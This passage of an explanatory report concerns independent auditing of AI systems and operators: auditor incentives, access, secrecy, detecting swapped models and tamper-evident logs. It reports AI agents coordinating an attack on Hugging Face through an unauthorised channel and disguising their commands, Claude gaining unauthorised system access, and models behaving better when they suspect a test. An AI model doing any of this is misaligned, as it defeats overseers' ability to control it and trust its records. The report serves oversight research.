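*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other 373 employers may have had no duty to publish a report, either because they don't use such tools or because their tools don't substantially assist or replace human judgement, which is the law's threshold. Employers can decide for themselves whether their tools meet it. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer had no duty to publish one or ignored its duty.

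The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. A bank regulator that relied on complaints to find gaps in a log could have the same problem, since rejected borrowers, like rejected candidates, rarely know what the software did.

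### The case for lighter rules and the case for stricter ones

Supporters of lighter rules argue that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". A compulsory audit under poor standards could be worse than none, because companies would pay for favorable reports that did little to lower *f*, the chance that a non-compliant operator gets one.

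Cost and secrecy are the other main objections. The European Union found that the AI Act was more burdensome than it had expected because standards were late and companies had to prepare without knowing what would count as compliance. Such costs are hardest on small companies. Developers also worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or security weaknesses. A loan log also contains private financial details that a bank should not keep for longer than it needs.

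Critics of the delay reply that companies had years to prepare. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, opposed the July changes outright. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) calls them a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply" and argues that they encourage industry lobbying. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is more even-handed, warning that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules and that waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. One way California's 2025 law on advanced AI addresses this dilemma is by making companies disclose evidence now that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

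The objection that standards are immature is strong against compulsory judgements of whether a system is fair or safe, but much weaker against rules about records, because counting decisions, naming the model version and detecting deletions do not require agreement on what fairness means. Storage need not cost much. If each entry were 10 kilobytes, the bank's 100,000 decisions a year would fill one gigabyte. Privacy is a better reason than storage cost to limit how long the bank keeps full entries, but an outside witness could hold fingerprints of them without seeing any applicant's details.

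Because the high-risk rules were delayed, the bank will decide about 133,000 applications between the original date and the new one without any duty under the AI Act to log them. Auditors can apply a better standard to old logs later, but not to decisions that nobody recorded.

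## Choosing, paying and admitting the auditor

From 2028, an AI developer covered by the Illinois law will choose and pay its own auditor, and will be able to require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, who risk losing a client if they are too strict. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a trial in India to test whether a different arrangement would make auditors who measured factory pollution more honest.

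### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

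But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233 in 2009 and 2010:

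1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

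A 20% chance of a repeat reading becomes a bigger threat as an auditor falsifies readings at more factories. If an auditor falsified readings at ten factories, and each had an independent 20% chance of a repeat, the chance of at least one repeat would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put the factory within the legal limit. The changes cut that share by 80%, to about 6%. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that average pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

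In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same firm's audits under the two systems, so it was not simply a result of the new terms attracting more honest auditors.

The 29% is a share of all readings, including those from factories that complied, so it understates *f*, the chance that a non-compliant operator gets a good report. If half of all readings were really above the limit, auditors would have passed 58% of the bad readings under the old system and 12% under the new one. If they also never failed a good reading, a report of compliance would have been correct 63% of the time under the old system and 89% under the new one.

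The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but they argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling. A government that adopted only the cheapest change for AI audits could not expect an 80% improvement.

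### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, but the conflict of interest does exist elsewhere. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

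The repeat measurements are harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney a few days later. A second auditor could collect new letters from the bank's applicants and check whether the decisions in them appear in its log. But if an auditor reports that an advanced model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, there is no measurement to repeat. A second auditor can only review the argument, and may reasonably reach a different judgement.

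Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models.

The biggest difference is access. Gujarat's auditors could take their own samples, so the main problem was whether they did so and reported the results honestly. The bank's auditor may be honest and still see only what the bank provides. A flat fee from a central fund would remove a reason to overlook the 400 applicants missing from the log, but it would not help the auditor find them.

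Factories under both systems in the trial still knew the audit dates in advance and could run cleaner on those days, much as an AI company could prepare for a scheduled visit. About 30% of factories in each group submitted no audit, in some cases because the rule did not apply to them. The new terms improved the reports but did not increase the number of factories that submitted one.

### Who could choose and pay

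Letting the operator choose and pay the auditor is practical because it needs no new institution, and the operator can pick an auditor that understands its systems and that it trusts with its secrets. Brundage and colleagues would limit the resulting conflict of interest by requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and making people wait before they move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

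A pooled fund is closest to what Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat. AI operators would pay a levy, and the fund would assign auditors and set their fees. The fees would have to cover the cost of the work, because an auditor with no reason to please the operator can still skimp on it. In Gujarat, that meant paying nearly twice the usual price. If the operators elected the fund's board, auditors would depend on them again.

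A regulator that appoints the auditor can use its legal powers to secure access for the auditor, as the EU's AI Office can when it appoints experts to evaluate a model. The operator then cannot dismiss an auditor for being strict. But the audits may be only as good as the regulator. New York City's department overlooked many potential violations of the city's hiring law, and a department that does so might also struggle to choose a good auditor.

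An insurer that covers the bank against claims over its loan decisions has its own money at risk, so it wants to know how the model behaves. But it only cares about losses it might have to pay for. Applicants who never learn that the bank improperly refused them make no claims, so the 400 missing applicants would cost the insurer nothing. An insurer that excludes AI risks from its policies has no reason to commission an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which exclusions they will allow.

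### What outside evaluators receive

An auditor can also work without charging anyone it audits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Brundage and colleagues note that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. They also note that developers usually negotiate access to confidential information case by case, on terms the public rarely sees. METR describes its terms in its reports, so outsiders can compare them.

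In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the risk that its models would sabotage human efforts. Anthropic provided the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review of it, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. This let METR examine the reasoning in detail, but a developer that wanted to mislead a reviewer could prepare its documents and staff to do so.

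Later reviews included criticism of Anthropic. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe enabled by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's files. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI doing research was very low.

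The terms still gave Anthropic a lot of control. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither. If developers can veto reviews, readers may see only the ones developers were willing to release.

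Anthropic announced broader access for METR on 15 October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access" and says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the new terms.

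METR had already been working inside Anthropic for two months, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and that METR held about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data on computing, staffing and test results. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours of work, compared with the 21,000 hours Price Waterhouse spent on McKesson's 1937 accounts.

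METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When it included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully judge METR's conclusions for themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could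 not discuss.

The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### An investigation at OpenAI

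In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They coordinated it on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

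OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the team back twice after the team questioned the data and reported gaps in it, and eventually supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the team could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. Some activity was still missing from the data, and about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated were false in places because agents had disguised the commands they ran. An auditor with generous access can therefore still be reading a record that the AI system has altered.

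OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so the team paraphrased some of the other passages.

METR took no fee, although it used about $400,000 worth of free model access. It also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR wrote that these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Even if an auditor refuses payment, an AI developer can stop inviting one that is strict, much as Gujarat's factories could replace theirs. A legal right of entry would solve that problem.

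Preparing for an outside investigation can turn up new evidence. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. SecurityWeek reports that in August 2026, while compiling material for METR's investigation of these cases, the company found a fourth case, from January, in a batch of transcripts that its first review had missed. Outsiders still depended on Anthropic to notice the missing batch and disclose it. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November 2026 but omits some of its work, includes no report on these incidents.

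### Levels of access

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors' access should match what the audit covers and how much confidence it is meant to give. That access could extend beyond model internals, records and interviews to how the company trains its models and uses its computing power. METR wants outside experts investigating an incident to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

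The table applies increasing levels of access to the bank.

| What the auditor can use | What it could check | What could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| The public website | How the system responds to test applications | The bank may treat real applicants differently |
| Documents and interviews chosen by the bank | Whether the bank's account is consistent | The bank may leave out an awkward document or person |
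| The bank's internal systems, as an employee would | Records and staff that the auditor chooses | Records may be false, or stored on a system the auditor does not know about |
| The model and its training data | Whether the model repeats a decision, and why it might refuse certain people | The bank may have used a different model for real decisions |

More access does not always give the auditor a better answer. An auditor checking whether the log is complete may learn more from 299 letters from applicants than from the model's source code. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. An auditor working inside the bank, for example, still needs to know which records to ask for.

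### The secrecy objection

Operators worry most about losing their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it, and can try to remove its safeguards. Training methods are also valuable to competitors. Anthropic adds that some safety information could help people misuse its models.

Each extra organisation that holds a developer's secrets, including an auditor, gives attackers another place to look for them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, and that attackers had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

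Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the operator's premises and equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. They can then read files without taking copies home. But an auditor without copies may be unable to prove later what it saw, as happened after Cruise's video call with regulators. The auditor could take away a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that would reveal a later change to the file without revealing its contents.

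Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team then has to rely on the judgement of the members who saw it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. But if the operator controls the AI that writes the summary, the summary is operator-held evidence, even if an independent auditor reads it.

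Protected computing can let an auditor get answers from the raw data without seeing it. The auditor writes a program, and the operator checks that it will not leak secrets. The program then runs where neither side can interfere with it and releases only the agreed answer. At the bank, the program could count how many people each rule had excluded without revealing any applicant's file. The auditor would still need to confirm that the bank had supplied the complete data.

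Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. The objection therefore supports controlling how auditors work much more strongly than it supports keeping them out. The case for keeping them out is weakest for the bank's log, because an auditor can count decisions without seeing the model weights.

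Publishing the evidence is harder, because competitors can read a public report. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated OpenAI, argues that relying on evaluators' private judgement is not enough. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that people cannot develop safety standards from opaque judgements. On that view, other researchers need to see the evidence to find errors and improve the methods. Anthropic holds that it cannot safely publish everything, so evaluators should examine the confidential evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

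Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the public gets a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators get the full version. Regulators who have the full report can check, from outside the company, whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a failure. Under the Illinois law, even the state receives only a version with permitted redactions.

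The auditor's right to describe what is missing from the published report is therefore important. Suppose the bank's auditor found the 400 missing applicants and the bank redacted the finding as confidential customer information. If the auditor could not say that the bank had removed something important, the report would look the same as one on a bank with a complete log.

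## Testing the deployed system from outside

An auditor can also collect evidence from outside the bank by applying for loans on its public website. The bank still makes every decision, but it does not know which applicants are testers, so its only sure way to pass is to treat everyone as it would treat an auditor. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in a similar way, because the cars' software did not detect that they were being tested.

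### Posing as a customer

Testers have to look like ordinary applicants, because the bank could pick them out if their applications all came from one office network or arrived in the week of a scheduled audit. Spreading the applications over a year makes them harder to notice. But a bank that updates its model every week will have used about 52 versions by the end, so the result is an average that may not describe any single version.

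Lending systems are harder to test than most online services. An invented applicant has no credit history, and US federal law makes it a crime to lie to an insured bank to influence a loan decision. A regulator might solve both problems if it had legal authority to use test identities and the credit bureaus agreed to create files for them. A private researcher would probably have to recruit real people who apply truthfully.

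In a matched-pair test, the auditor submits two applications that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's sex, and compares the decisions. Researchers have used this method on employers and landlords for decades. In an American experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 fictitious résumés. Those with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

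Suppose a regulator tests whether the bank treats men and women differently by submitting pairs of similar applications, one from a man and one from a woman. Two applications with the same name and address would look suspicious, so those details have to differ within each pair. The regulator therefore decides at random which address goes to the man and which of the two applies first. It also submits some pairs in which both applicants are men, to learn how often the bank gives similar applicants different answers for reasons unrelated to sex.

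Each pair has four possible outcomes. If the bank approves both applicants in 64% of pairs, neither in 28%, only the man in 6% and only the woman in 2%, it approves 70% of men and 66% of women. Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer don't show which sex the bank favours, so the test uses only the 8% in which the answers differ. If sex made no difference, those pairs would be as likely to favour the woman as the man.

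Let *s* be the share of pairs that split and *g* the gap between the two approval rates. The number of pairs the regulator needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96√*s* + 0.842√(*s* − *g*²))² / *g*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.842 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. With *s* at 0.08 and *g* at 0.04, the regulator needs about 390 pairs, or 780 applications. It should expect about 31 splits, most of them favouring men. If 24 favoured men and 8 favoured women, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided only about seven times in 1,000. Without pairing, the regulator would need about 4,270 applications to detect the same gap.

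| Only the man approved | Only the woman approved | Gap | Pairs needed for 80% power | Power with 390 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 4 points | 390 | 80% |
| 4% | 2% | 2 points | 1,180 | 36% |
| 3% | 2% | 1 point | 3,920 | 14% |

With 390 pairs, *f* (the chance that a non-compliant operator gets a good report) is therefore 0.20 for a bank with a four-point gap and 0.86 for one with a one-point gap. The regulator could send 15 applications a week for a year without attracting much attention. Sending all 780 in one week would test a single version of the model, but would raise that week's applications by about 40%.

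A matched pair shows only the effect of the chosen attribute by itself. If the bank's model refuses part-time workers, and more women than men work part-time, the model will refuse women more often. But it will refuse both members of a part-time pair, so the pair will show no difference. To detect this effect, the auditor needs records of real applicants.

Applicants can donate those records by giving the auditor their decision letters and a copy of what they told the bank. The bank made these decisions about real applicants, so it could not have staged them for the auditor. But donors are not a random sample. If the bank refuses 30% of applicants, and those it refuses are three times as likely to donate, 56% of the donated records will be refusals. Donations are therefore poor evidence of how often the bank refuses people, but better evidence about individual decisions, such as a refusal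 that breaks a stated rule.

### Which model is answering?

The bank may pay a supplier to run a named language model that reads applications. The supplier could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, and the bank would see only the text that came back. For the claim that the named model answers every request, the supplier is the operator, and the bank is an outsider who has to check it.

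Asking a model what it is does not establish which model is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models usually gave only their family name and developer, and that an instruction from the operator could often make them answer falsely.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test. It needs a trusted copy of the model, which the auditor can get if the developer has published the weights. The test has four steps:

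1. The auditor sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to the trusted copy.
2. To score how similar two answers are, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same character or word fragment.
3. The auditor adds the average similarity between two of the service's answers to the average between two of the copy's answers, then subtracts twice the average between one of each. If the two models are the same, the result should be close to zero.
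4. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates. If the real result is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the service is not behaving like the copy.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of change. These included watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text, and quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantization, to 16-bit numbers.

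In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a company's service for one of four Llama models published by Meta. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failed test does not prove that a company swapped the model, since compression or a wrong setting could have the same effect, but some differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one Llama model were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were. One of the researchers, Liang, had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The researchers disclosed this connection, and told none of the companies about the work before publishing it.

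Cai and colleagues later found ways around the test. They mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original, and when 20% came from the compressed model, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it caught 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time even without mixing. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Exam scores barely helped either, because compressing one large Llama model to 8 bits lowered its score on a general-knowledge test only from 78.2% to 77.8%.

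An operator could also keep a list of well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with prompts that look like normal traffic. For each prompt, the auditor generates many answers with a trusted copy of the model and finds where the service's single answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks will be spread about evenly over many prompts.

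In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three unofficial resellers of well-known models. They did not contact the resellers, because this could have changed how the services behaved. They used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with a database of answers from known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed to match the advertised model. Two of the resellers sold access to OpenAI's GPT-5, but the answers looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. The researchers chose popular resellers and do not claim that the result applies to others.

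They also built six endpoints, three that served the claimed model and three that served substitutes. Fingerprinting missed 5% of the substitutions, while the test by Gao and colleagues missed about 19%. But passing a fingerprint test does not guarantee the expected service. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

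The newest test, from *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), allows for honest companies running the same model with different settings. It uses a trusted copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely that model would have been to write each answer. It then corrects for settings that shift all the answers together and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. If a service sends 10% of its requests to another model, most answers will look normal and a few will stand out.

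With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in fees, this test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 ordinary endpoints. On short answers, adapted versions of the tests by Gao and Zhu never caught 10% substitution by the main substitutes.

Tests still miss small changes. On short answers, Mei and colleagues flagged at most 1.3% of cases in which a service had compressed the model to 4 bits. They also had trouble detecting the previous release of the same model, and in one setting caught it at most 7% of the time even when it answered a quarter of the requests. Such changes may alter few answers, but the bank's borderline applicants are the most likely to receive a different decision.

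These tests also need long answers and published weights, but a loan decision is only a yes or a no, and the bank's model is private. If the bank gave the auditor a copy of its model, the auditor could check whether the copy made the same decisions as the website. Suppose 10% of applications go to a substitute that disagrees with the audited model one time in 20. On average, one decision in 200 will differ, so the auditor will need about 600 applications for a 95% chance of seeing a difference. Attestation, a statement signed by the operator's hardware about which model it loaded, can also detect substitution, but the operator has to provide it.

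Outsiders sometimes test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second-place rank on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. The public version later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but the site's managers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. An auditor can avoid testing the wrong version by getting the model the way a customer does.

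### When the operator recognises the auditor

If the bank knows which applications come from the auditor, it can answer them differently. Researchers have studied what an auditor can still learn in that case.

Yan and Zhang proposed one solution in 2022, which they called manipulation-proof auditing. The operator must always give the same answer to the same question. The auditor keeps asking questions until every model that could have given those answers has nearly the same fairness score. If the operator then switches to another model that fits those answers, the score will hardly change.

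This works well for simple models. Suppose the auditor knows that the bank approves everyone above a single income limit somewhere between zero and $100,000. The auditor can locate the limit to within $100 in ten questions by halving the range each time, and the bank then cannot move the limit by more than $100 without contradicting its answers. A modern AI model can fit almost any pattern, so its answers about 1,000 applicants do not determine how it treats the other 99,000. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) shows that when a model can fit any data, no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random.

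Assuming consistency may also make auditing look easier than it is. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider an operator that answers the auditor through one channel and its customers through another. The operator knows the auditor's questions and how the auditor will measure fairness, so it can usually choose answers that pass. They prove that an auditor who sees only that one channel cannot detect the manipulation, however many questions it asks. They cite a case from the 2024 European elections, when researchers found that data from TikTok's official service did not match what its users saw.

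The remedy is a second source that the operator does not control, such as donated decision letters. It does not have to match the first perfectly. Suppose the auditor puts 100 donors' details through the bank's official test channel and compares the answers with the donors' letters. Donors make mistakes when copying their details, so 5% of the answers will differ even if the bank is honest. If the bank changes 10% of its answers for the auditor, the share that differ rises to

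0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14

The auditor could investigate if ten or more answers differ. An honest bank would reach that number about 3% of the time and the dishonest one about 91% of the time. In an experiment on a standard dataset, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 such comparisons.

The auditor has to estimate the 5% error rate without the bank's help. If the bank persuaded the auditor that 14% of answers normally differ, its manipulation would look like ordinary error.

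An auditor can also check the system's answers against private knowledge of what they should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines when this exposes a dishonest operator, but warns that an operator can change its model after a one-off audit. Unannounced testing makes it harder for the operator to give testers special answers or change the model once they leave, because it doesn't know who they are or when they will return.

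### When the model recognises the test

A language model may recognise a test even if its operator does not. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

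Models sometimes behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

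Anthropic found signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated tests of Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little about how the model's behaviour changed, so readers cannot tell whether the test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

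Outside tests could err in either direction, because models also mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI security test in July 2026, the earlier Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

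Unannounced testing removes clues from the operator, such as a special account or a scheduled date, but not clues in the test itself. A conventional credit-scoring model cannot recognise a test, but a language model reading a loan application might recognise one from an implausibly tidy work history or an employer that does not exist. Testers can make this less likely by closely copying the details of real applications. They can also compare the bank's decisions on test applications with its decisions on similar donated ones. A large difference would suggest that the bank's staff or system had recognised the tests. Donated records avoid the problem better than any test because the auditor plays no part in the decision.

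### Bans and terms of service

Many companies' terms of service forbid false accounts or automated requests, and a company can close an account it suspects belongs to a tester. Companies can also disrupt research that relies on records donated by users. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited its privacy obligations under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

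The law protects testers only partly. In 2020 a US federal court concluded that researchers who used false accounts to test job websites for discrimination would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. The ruling did not stop companies from banning researchers or suing them for breach of contract.

Usage limits can hinder testing even when the operator doesn't ban it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a cap on requests may prevent evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. If the bank accepted only one application per person, the regulator's matched-pair test would need 780 identities.

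Operators have good reasons for some of these rules, because fraudsters also open false accounts and send requests in bulk. As a compromise, testers could register their identities with the regulator beforehand, and the regulator could reveal them to the bank only after the test. The bank could keep banning suspicious accounts, but would have to restore any that turned out to belong to registered testers.

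### Rare failures and internal uses

Outside tests are poor at finding rare failures. If the bank's model makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 decisions, it will make about ten a year, and an auditor would need about 30,000 test applications for a 95% chance of seeing one. That assumes the mistakes happen at random. If they occur only for applicants with an unusual combination of circumstances, the auditor could send any number of ordinary applications and never trigger one. For this reason, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators should be able to inspect a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

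The public version of a model can also hide what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards around a released model may block dangerous answers the model could otherwise give. An outsider who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filter.

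Outsiders cannot test AI agents that write code inside a company, because those agents have no public website. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) therefore proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer, starting with a pilot at OpenAI.

Part of the bank's lending system is internal too. Suppose staff review the model's recommendations and overrule 5% of them. A tester who receives a refusal cannot tell whether the model or an employee made the decision, and sending more applications would not help. The auditor could find out only from a record that the bank's system made at the time.

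## Keeping logs that the operator cannot quietly change

A bank may have months to edit its records before an auditor sees them. A tamper-evident log makes any edit detectable, though not impossible, as long as someone outside the bank holds a small piece of data from before the edit.

### From a hash to a witnessed chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice for these logs, produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always give the same hash, but changing "refused" to "approved" in a loan record gives a completely different one. Finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

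If the bank stored a separate hash for each decision, an employee could delete a decision and its hash together. A hash chain links the entries to prevent this. If *e*(*i*) is the *i*th entry and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ *e*(*i*))

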